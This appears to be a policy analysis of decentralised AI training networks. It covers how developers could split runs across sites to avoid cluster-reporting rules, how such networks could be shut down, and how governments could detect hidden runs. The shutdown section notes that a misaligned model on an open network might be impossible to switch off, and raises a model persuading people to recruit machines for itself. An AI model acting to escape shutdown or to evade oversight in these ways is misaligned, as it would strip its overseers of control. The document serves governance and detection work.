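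The proposal also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Raising the speed made the definition narrower, but dropping the location made it wider, because two distant sites could now count as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. Some of the links described earlier show the effect:

| Link | Gigabits per second | One cluster under the 2023 order? | One cluster under the 2024 proposal? |
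|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber's two sites, 84 km apart | 111,200 | No | Probably |
| Core Automation's two sites, 14,500 km apart | 25 | No | No |
| Google's four US regions | 2–5 | No | No |

The proposal would therefore have covered companies that buy very fast links, if their combined chips were powerful enough and regulators accepted a long-distance link as "data center networking". It would have missed sites that synchronise rarely over slower links.

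The speed limit for a reportable cluster was also high. At the H100's peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a cluster needed 50,000 chips to reach 10²⁰. That takes roughly 75 megawatts at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus used. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster just below the limit could complete a large run quickly:

time for 10²⁶ FLOP = 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

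A developer could thus have trained a model above the order's threshold for models on a single unreported cluster. The model rule would still have required a report, so the two rules together worked better than the cluster rule alone.

Owners of linked data centres would mostly still have had to report them. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design uses about four times as much power as a cluster at the reporting limit, so it would have counted on its own. But the order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power, which wouldn't show that several sites were training one model.

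The order had a weaker rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring the companies to report these customers' large training runs. Until the department chose its own definition, a run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met all three conditions. A run split between data centres would have fallen outside this definition, however large it was.

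Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Ansari attributes the repeal to Executive Order 14179, but that later order (Federal Register, 2025) already describes 14110 as revoked and directs officials to review everything done under it. The repeal also removed the instruction behind the Commerce Department's proposal. The EU, California and New York laws discussed here set rules for models, so they have no cluster limit for a developer to stay under.

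### Splitting a run to avoid a report

Compute structuring takes its name from a banking offence. American banks have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000. A customer with $27,000 could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000 on different days. By law, banks have to add up a customer's cash deposits over a day, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly.

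A cluster rule without similar provisions is easy to avoid. An owner with three clusters, each just under the limit, would have nothing to report, even if all three were training the same model. Neither the order's definition nor the Commerce Department's proposal required an owner's clusters to be counted together or prohibited splitting a cluster to avoid a report.

A rule on models works more like income tax, which depends on total income, so splitting a salary across three bank accounts doesn't reduce the tax due. A developer who splits a training run likewise keeps the same legal duties and breaks the law by ignoring them. Splitting only helps the developer hide the violation. A prosecutor would have to show that the sites were training one model, but wouldn't need a separate law against structuring.

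A bank sees its customer's deposits and makes the report itself, so the customer can't avoid a report by staying silent. A cloud company could do the same for rented chips, but only for the part of a training run on its own machines. The comparison with banking fails for developers who own their chips, because they have no equivalent company to report their runs.

### Applying the EU rules to Covenant-72B

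Covenant-72B is a good test of the EU rules because at least 70 participant IDs contributed to it.

The model almost certainly counts as general-purpose. It generates text, can answer questions on many subjects, and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, almost five times the Commission's guideline figure. For this purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each round, but about 24 submitted updates. If the 4.8 × 10²³ leaves out the rejected updates, adding them would bring the total to about 6.8 × 10²³, which would not change the conclusion.

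The systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ is 21 times Covenant-72B's training compute. The network would have needed about 3.7 years to reach it at the speed of a full 20-node round. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It is very unlikely to designate Covenant-72B, which performs about as well as a model Meta released in 2023.

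The harder part is deciding who has the legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. When several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the facts.

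Covenant AI fits the description of a coordinator well. It started the run, and its organisers limited how many nodes could contribute and changed the training schedule. If it released the model under its own name, it is the provider. The website hosting the weights and the people who supplied chips are not providers.

The choice of provider makes a big difference. Dividing the training compute equally among the contributing places in each round gives

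4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 16.9 ≈ 2.8 × 10²² FLOP

Even a node that took part in every round would therefore have contributed well under 10²³ FLOP. If the law treated each contributor as the developer of only their own part, none of them would count as having trained a general-purpose model.

Offering a model for download, even for free, can count as placing it on the market if done in the course of a commercial activity. Unpaid hobbyists might argue that their activity isn't commercial, but a start-up whose network pays contributors in a tradable currency would have a much weaker argument. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market.

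Covenant AI's duties would be fairly light if the release met the Act's open-source conditions. The licence has to let anyone use, change and share the model for free, and the weights and basic information about the model have to be public. An exempt provider doesn't need to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. Nor does it need to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and has to publish a summary of its training data. Paying contributors probably doesn't affect the exemption, which concerns charges for using the model.

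Covenant-72B began training in September 2025, so it doesn't qualify for the extra time given to models released before 2 August 2025. The founder left the month after the model's release, which wouldn't end the company's duties but might make them harder to enforce.

### When the provider is less clear

Some networks can't use the open-source exemption. Pluralis, for example, wants to prevent any participant from holding all of a model's weights, so it can't publish them. If it offered a general-purpose model of this kind in the EU, it would have all the basic duties. Pluralis-8B, at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, is below the guideline figure for general-purpose models.

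The Commission normally treats people who modify an existing model as providers only if they use more than a third as much compute as the original training took. For Llama 3.1-405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 26 times as much as the whole Covenant-72B run. Typical fine-tuning uses far less, so someone could adapt a large open model for a harmful task without taking on a provider's obligations.

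The one-third rule is also awkward for models that many groups improve in turn, as in Teutonic's training contest. If ten groups each add 30% of the original compute, together they quadruple the total, but none passes the one-third threshold. If an organiser runs the process and releases the result, the Commission could treat that organiser as the provider. Without an organiser, it isn't clear who would have to notify the Commission if the total crossed 10²⁵ FLOP.

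A developer who secretly trained a model on many small sites might have no duties under the EU Act if they kept it for purposes the Act doesn't cover. The Act applies to models on the market, which includes models used internally to provide a service to others or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. The American order didn't have this gap, because it required reports on planned and ongoing training.

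In the United States, SB 53 is hard to apply to open networks. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts training, a model using or intending to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a thousand people each supplied a thousandth of that compute, a court would have to decide whether the organiser had "used" everyone's chips. The Commerce Department tried to avoid this kind of problem in its 2024 proposal by defining a company to include "any other organized group of persons", whether or not it made a profit.

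Such definitions work only if someone can answer for the group. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between networks where one server combines the updates and networks where an organisation manages the participants. Either arrangement gives a regulator someone to contact, but a fully decentralised network would have neither a central server nor an organiser. The EU could perhaps treat the whole group as the provider, but it would still need to find a person or company able to carry out the duties or pay a fine.

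## Can an open training network be stopped, and should it be?

A training network with nobody to fine may also have nobody who can switch it off. Alexander Long called this the "no-off problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, although he founded Pluralis Research, a company that builds such networks.

### The no-off problem

A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but a model on an open network can keep running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. To stop it, owners in many countries would have to withdraw their machines at about the same time, and newcomers would have to stay away. Long's proposed system, Protocol Learning, adds a financial obstacle because it pays contributors with a share in the model. Contributors who came to think the model was dangerous would have to give up income,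 and others would have to refuse to take their place. Long also considers a more extreme case, in which a highly persuasive model recruits new machines for itself.

A simple calculation shows how well spare copies protect a network. Suppose a model has 7 stages and 16 machines hold each one, roughly the layout of Pluralis-8B. If each owner quits independently with probability q, then

chance that a whole model survives = (1 − q¹⁶)⁷

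If 80% of owners quit, the model has an 82% chance of surviving, and if 90% quit, it still has a 24% chance. The remaining machines would be very slow, but newcomers could copy the model's stages from them and restore the missing capacity. A coordinated withdrawal would be much more effective at stopping the model. If all 16 holders of one stage left together, the model would stop unless someone had saved that stage elsewhere. Long writes that all participants must agree to pull out, which overstates the difficulty for a network of this kind.

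Long also describes an emergency brake, in which outsiders join a dangerous run and ruin it with bad gradients. Whether this works depends on how the network checks contributions. One option is to take a deposit from each contributor, recompute a random sample of the work, and destroy the deposit of anyone who sent a wrong result. Cheating then loses money on average if

chance of a check × deposit > cost of doing the work honestly

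With a $100 deposit and a check on one contribution in 20, a participant loses $5 on average for each bad contribution. That would deter a cheat who saves $2 by skipping the work, but not a government trying to stop the run. If networks could check every contribution with little computation, Long expects that the government would be left with only measures such as physically disrupting communications. No method of doing this exists for large models, partly because rounding can produce slightly different results when different machines run the same calculation, even if nobody cheats.

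Stopping a training network by sending it harmful updates has two drawbacks. First, vandals and rivals can use the same method, so every network has a reason to block it. Covenant-72B's organisers had already begun to do so by scoring updates and shrinking unusually large ones. Second, the method affects only training, so people could still use a finished model.

### Joining without permission

On a peer-to-peer network, machines communicate directly. They can find each other through a distributed hash table, a directory split among them. In Pluralis-8B, each machine renewed its entry every 30 seconds, and unrenewed entries expired. A machine that crashed therefore dropped out of the directory, and the others sent their work elsewhere.

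In the fully decentralised design that Kryś and colleagues describe, nobody approves new members. The other machines check a newcomer's work with cryptographic proofs, so they don't need to trust its owner. They also combine updates among themselves, and a replacement machine gets its instructions from its neighbours.

Networks described as "permissionless" often still control who takes part. Avraham and colleagues call Pluralis-8B permissionless, but every machine had to apply to a Pluralis service called the Authorizer. The Authorizer could check the machine's hardware, connection and software, and it assigned the machine to a stage. It then issued a signed credential that other machines verified when they connected. The credential soon expired, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by refusing to renew it.

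### Who could stop today's networks?

Pluralis could also have stopped the whole run. Only its machines held the model's first and last stages and averaged the weights, so switching them off would have left contributors with only the middle stages. Contributors also got their starting weights from the company's cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

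Covenant-72B depended on other intermediaries. Its nodes exchanged updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates counted in each round. Payments went through Bittensor, a blockchain network that hosts many AI projects, called subnets. The Opentensor Foundation controls which operators can add records to the blockchain, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. Three people manage the digital signatures needed to upgrade the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

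According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate the company's training runs "with no human intermediary". But people still decided who could join the Consilience run and, before it, INTELLECT-1.

Courts and regulators therefore have several places to act, and a fully peer-to-peer design would remove most of them:

| Control point | What an authority could order | In a fully peer-to-peer network |
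|---|---|---|
| Organiser | End the run | Gone |
| Admission service | Stop issuing and renewing credentials | Gone |
| Validator | Reject all updates | Gone, or divided among many participants |
| Organiser's own machines | Switch off essential stages | Gone |
| Cloud storage | Block the files | Gone |
| Blockchain | Change the rules or stop payments | Remains if a few people control the chain |
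| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Stop trading the network's currency | Remains if the network pays in cryptocurrency |
| Chip owners and cloud companies | Disconnect the machines | Remains |

The last of these works best on a small network. A determined government could probably have traced many of the owners of Covenant-72B's nodes. It would have had more trouble tracing the owners of the hundreds of outside machines in Pluralis-8B, and it would have little hope of doing so for a million machines spread around the world.

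Pluralis has begun to remove control points. In its Pluralis-13B test in September 2026, machines passed data directly to one another instead of through central coordinators. The company also introduced a "Metadata Store" to help the machines coordinate. If Pluralis runs that store itself, the store is a new control point.

### What became of the networks in 2026

Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor tested whether a network could continue without its organiser. The company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling upgrades and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves denied being able to suspend payments but did not address the claim about upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network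 as TAO Falls 15%* reported a new website's unproven allegation that 38 of 41 upgrades had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled.

Four days after Covenant left, Steeves had rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. The co-founder of another Bittensor project said that training would continue "with or without Sam" (TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*). Losing the company that ran the subnet didn't end it, which partly supports Long's warning. But the restart depended on one influential person, so a court with power over Steeves might have achieved more than one with power over Covenant AI.

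Bittensor was still active in September, when more than 70 subnet teams attended a summit and one announced an 8-billion-parameter training run that had cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). That sum buys very little training for a model of this size. Covenant AI is building its own marketplace for computing power, according to IQ.wiki.

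Other pioneers changed direction. After Consilience, Nous Research turned to smaller experiments and further training of a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model. Prime Intellect moved closer to an ordinary cloud business. In May 2026 it launched a managed service that improves customers' models with reinforcement learning, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*.

### The case for open networks

Supporters mainly want to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If most pupils learn from a handful of models, the companies behind them will influence how a generation understands politics and economics, including whether it thinks oligopolies are bad. Smaller countries that can't afford to train their own models face a similar problem. An open network would let them contribute chips in return for part-ownership and a say in the design. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer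 horcht auf* reports that Jack Clark has called decentralised training a "political technology" for this reason.

Wider access could also cover a model's data, code and development, as well as the right to download the finished model. In *A Third Path*, the founder of Pluralis complains that outsiders can't see or change the training data for Meta's Llama models, or help develop the next one. If the data and code were public, outsiders could look for hidden flaws, including harmful behaviour planted during training.

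Access to private data may be the most distinctive advantage of an open training network. Kryś and colleagues note that people and companies hold large amounts of useful data, such as conversations and car sensor readings, that they don't want to hand over. They could train on it locally and send only updates to the network. The data would not have to cross a border, which might make it easier for countries to work together. But updates can reveal some of the data behind them, so they would need extra protection. The main open runs, Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B and Consilience, all used public datasets, so they haven't tested the idea.

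### The case against

Open networks could spread dangerous capabilities to people who can't get them now. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if companies stopped releasing their models' weights. It might also be unclear who was legally responsible for a harmful model, and recalling the model might be impossible.

Kryś and colleagues also worry about losing the ability to shut down a model that is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or that people are misusing. Governments keep some of this ability even after a company publishes a model's weights, because serving the model to many users takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters. If a peer-to-peer network both trained the model and answered users' requests, governments could lose that remaining ability.

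### Does decentralisation lower the overall risk?

Long calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning, but concludes that the approach would make frontier AI safer overall. Long's argument begins by inferring from Bitcoin mining that a network with good incentives could gather far more computing power than any company. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw.

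That comparison is out of date because the chips at Amazon's New Carlisle site now use about 1 gigawatt, which cuts the ratio for a single site to roughly 16. Bitcoin's example also doesn't show that a network could outbid AI companies for chips that can train models.

If networks did become that powerful, Long expects companies to cooperate and stop racing to build better models, a race that often compromises safety. But companies that can copy a network's methods have little reason to share their chips. Networks can race as well. When Steeves took over Covenant's subnet, he promised to do in a week what had taken Covenant three months. Long's payment system could strengthen the incentive to race, because a share in a more useful model is worth more and safety testing costs money.

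The claim about transparency holds only for some networks. Covenant AI and Pluralis named their main training datasets, but Dendrite Holdings' description of Teutonic-I doesn't identify the 12 datasets behind the contest, and participants could train however they liked. Dendrite Holdings also warns that "no safety alignment is documented". Openness therefore depends on what organisers and participants choose to publish. Even complete openness about the intended data wouldn't remove the risk of planted behaviour, as Long claims, because a participant could secretly train on something else.

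Long also expects shared control to restrain misuse, since many participants would have to agree before anyone could adapt the model for a harmful purpose. But those participants would profit from the model's use, and Long accepts that those with more compute would have more influence. The fight over Bittensor shows how hard it can be to tell who really controls a network.

This safeguard also requires that nobody can take a complete copy of the model. Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I fail that test because anyone can download and modify them. Pluralis is trying to build models that would pass it. Splitting the weights among machines isn't enough, because someone could join repeatedly and collect the stages one by one. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the stages regularly so that pieces from different times don't fit together.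 In simplified form, one machine multiplies its weights A by a matrix T, and the next machine cancels this out in its own weights B:

(A × T) × (T⁻¹ × B) = A × B

The model still gives the same answers after the stages change, but the old version of stage A no longer works with the new version of stage B. Changing the stages every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by only 3%. Participants who together held every stage at the same moment would still have matching pieces. If the method worked, it would make malicious fine-tuning harder, but would also stop outside safety researchers from examining the full weights.

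The benefits Long describes therefore depend on networks becoming much larger, or on organisers making particular choices. The no-off problem is harder to avoid, because it gets worse as control points are removed. Long doesn't estimate how large the benefits or the problem would be, so the conclusion that overall risk would fall is not well supported.

None of this is a strong reason to shut down today's networks. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging them by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what already exists. That risk is small at present because more capable models are already free to download.

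The answer would change if a network approached the frontier while removing its last control points. Pluralis' Authorizer suggests that a network can keep an off switch without slowing training, since machines verify each other's credentials without contacting the Authorizer. If Pluralis stopped renewing the credentials, the run would wind down as they expired, unless enough participants changed their software to ignore them and together held the whole model. Keeping such a switch means trusting whoever controls it, which many supporters of open networks want to avoid.

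## Which ways of detecting large training runs would still work?

Someone who wants to train a large model in secret can do without a large building but still needs chips, money and staff. Rahman assessed six measures that a government could use to find such a run or make it harder. The ratings assume that the government has managed to put each measure in place:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
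|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

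These are one researcher's judgements, not test results, but the reasons for rejecting the last two measures are convincing. In Rahman's simulations, a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about 90 times as much if every site has 10 megabits per second instead of 100. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a government would have to slow nearly everyone's internet and stop wealthy developers from buying faster lines. Traffic monitoring fails because almost all internet traffic is encrypted and a training run doesn't send enough data to stand out.

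### Tracking the chips

A chip registry would require owners to report every AI chip they acquire, transfer or scrap. Rahman considers this especially effective against training spread across small sites, which wastes compute and so needs more chips than an ordinary run.

The smaller the run, the more complete the registry has to be. A frontier run in late 2026 needs 2% to 4% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips for 100 days, so a registry covering 99% of them would leave too few for a secret one. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 1,450 H100s for 100 days, or one chip in 14,000. Using small sites is less efficient, which raises this to about one in 5,000. No registry is likely to be complete enough to rule out a hidden run of that size, so a registry would be much better at ruling out hidden frontier runs.

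Chip smuggling shows how incomplete today's records are. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that the smuggling happens somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

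Huang also told the senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, after Nvidia was unable to inspect some shipments. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Huang insisted that Nvidia had also complied, but lawmakers who questioned its general counsel the day before were left doubting how rigorous its controls were, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

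The hearing showed that even the manufacturer can't say where all its chips end up, though it didn't establish how many have gone missing. Refusing to sell more chips to a suspicious customer also doesn't recover the ones already sold.

Estimates of the scale of the diversion differ widely. In October 2026, Nvidia called it insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth.

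A number of chips that hardly affects China's total supply could still be enough for a hidden training run. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. At H100 speed, 10,000 chips could carry out 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, almost seven times the EU threshold.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to show where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity cryptographically, so that another machine can't answer for it. The server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light,

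greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Light is slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Delays along the route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Checks from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

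Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to find a room of servers, since a circle with that radius can contain a whole city. The method works better for checking what owners have told a registry. Rahman adds that authorities would notice if a large number of chips stopped responding.

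The US Congress is close to requiring something like this. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the Act got the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

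Much depends on which methods the government accepts. The bill allows site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signal checks, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting. Signal checks are the hardest to get around, and CSET also found them the cheapest. Sworn statements look weak after the Senate hearing, because a company can truthfully swear that it sold a machine to a lawful buyer without knowing where the machine went next.

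In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill in the House of Representatives, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software judges location partly by signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas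 now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has announced no penalties for customers who don't cooperate.

The Chip Security Act is an export law, so it wouldn't reveal a developer who used American chips at many small sites inside the United States. It would only locate chips, and wouldn't give anyone the power to switch off those found in the wrong place.

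### Licences, network limits and chips already sold

Expiring licences would give the authorities the power to disable chips. Each chip would stop working after a set time unless the authorities renewed its licence, so a smuggled chip would become useless by default. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

This measure is riskier for honest users than a location check, because whoever issues the licences could shut down a company's or a country's computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises caution with tools that both monitor and enforce, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

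Another proposal would make chips accept fast connections only from an approved group of other chips. Rahman says this would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs. That seems too optimistic, because DiLoCo's main advantage is that it works over slow connections. The limit would stop someone from joining thousands of loose chips into one large cluster. To stop training across small sites, it would also have to restrict ordinary internet traffic, which would interfere with many legitimate uses.

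These measures do little about chips that people already own. Most of those chips lack the necessary features, and Rahman says manufacturers can't add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware (its built-in control software). Some can prove their identity, which engineers have demonstrated with the H100. But this requires the owner's cooperation, and an owner with something to hide can refuse to install an update.

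The law is also aimed mainly at new shipments. As first introduced, the Chip Security Act required a chip to have the tracking feature before a company exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, according to text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. It would therefore not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its current owner.

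Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that tools able to resist a competent government are probably two to five years away. They think engineers might then fit these tools to existing chips within one or two years, but only if the authorities already know where the chips are. The problem of untracked chips should shrink because AI chips usually work for only a few years, but new training methods can combine old and new chips, which keeps the old ones useful for longer. Scher and colleagues also point out that the risk depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total.

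### Registering small clusters

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest plan for finding chips, an agreement backed by a coalition that the United States and China would lead. This is the MIRI treaty that the evader in Rahman's simulations tries to get round. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

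Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. It would send the coalition a list of these clusters, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Few individuals would exceed the limit by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, those chips would take a week to carry out 10²² FLOP and two years to carry out 10²⁴.

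The agreement also tries to prevent compute structuring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition would cover small sites that train one model together, however slow the connections between them. Countries would also have to not break up clusters to avoid the limit. The American cluster rule of 2023 had no such provisions. A developer couldn't legally split a run under the agreement, but the authorities would still have to find the sites.

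Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of how hard that would be. The table adds the power each site would need at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and the time it would take to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 1.4 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 2 weeks | Probably fairly easy |
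| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 5 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | 4 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 25 years | Challenging |

These estimates are more optimistic than Epoch AI's, mainly because a government can demand sales records, question technicians who build data centres and send the police. Intelligence agencies can also search for sites abroad. But a single site with 1,000 H100s could reach the EU threshold in five months, and Scher and colleagues don't know whether authorities would find it.

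Rahman found that a limit based only on speed lets a site hold a much larger model without needing to register if its chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman therefore proposed that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues' text now includes this limit.

By Rahman's estimates, the memory limit would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold by about 60%. An evader would need roughly five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a 10²⁵ run would cost about 50% more, rising from $31 million to about $46 million. That increase wouldn't deter a government or a large company. The extra sites would probably be a bigger obstacle, because each one needs equipment, space and people to maintain it.

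Rahman rates the memory limit's burden as low because ordinary workstations and a standard server with eight H100s stay well below it. Fewer machines will stay below it as chips improve. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s already exceeds both limits, since it is about as fast as 18 H100s and has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Every participant in Covenant-72B had at least that much hardware.

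The agreement would severely restrict open networks in general. INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B all used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs of that size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility. An open network has no such facility, so its members would probably have to move their chips into a few declared facilities.

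Better algorithms make any fixed limit less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a government has to lower its cluster limit at the same rate to guard against the same capabilities. After three years, a limit of 16 H100s would have fallen to 16 ÷ 27, or about 0.6 of an H100. The limit would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient AI. This would be a far heavier burden than registering chips, and Rahman's ratings don't include it.

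### Checking what known sites are doing

A registered data centre could still take part in a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues studied how countries could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months, drawing on interviews with 18 experts. They describe six layers of verification and argue that each could, if fully developed, verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
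|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Serious unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work, and meters show whether it accounts for all the computing | Needs trusted clusters and new technology |
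| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Hard for other countries to confirm |

Inspectors could use power meters to check a data centre's records of what its chips were doing. If the readings imply that the chips did 100 units of work and the records account for only 70, inspectors would want to know what the other 30 were for. This could expose a large site that was secretly contributing to a run elsewhere, so the method is well suited to detecting training across linked data centres.

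Meters and taps can't reveal an undeclared site, because someone has to install them there. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as a separate task. For now, that search would depend mainly on staff and intelligence agencies. They expect the methods that rely on people to be usable soonest, while owners could probably evade the technical ones until much more research is done.

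Decentralised training also weakens one cheap way of checking a known site. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the site's chips with slow cables, so that they can answer users' requests but can't train a model. This relies on training needing much more bandwidth than answering requests, and methods like DiLoCo reduce that difference. The cables could still limit the size of the model, since chips that share one copy of it need fast connections. But they couldn't stop a site from generating answers for reinforcement learning, because that is the same work as answering users.

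### Why more sites mean more witnesses

A small team can run a training cluster in one secure building. Hundreds of sites need many more people to buy the equipment, install it and repair it, and any of them could report the operation. If n people know about it and each has a probability p of reporting it,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person involved independently has only a 1% chance of reporting a training run, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 10 people, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. A memory limit that forces an evader to use five times as many sites therefore also makes whistleblower programmes more effective, because more people are involved.

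Rahman notes that evaders face a trade-off, because a long run gives people more time to talk and a fast one needs more sites. In a simple model where each person is equally likely to report the run in any given month, doing it in half the time with twice as many people leaves the overall risk the same. Extra replicas also waste compute, so finishing in half the time would take somewhat more than twice as many chips.

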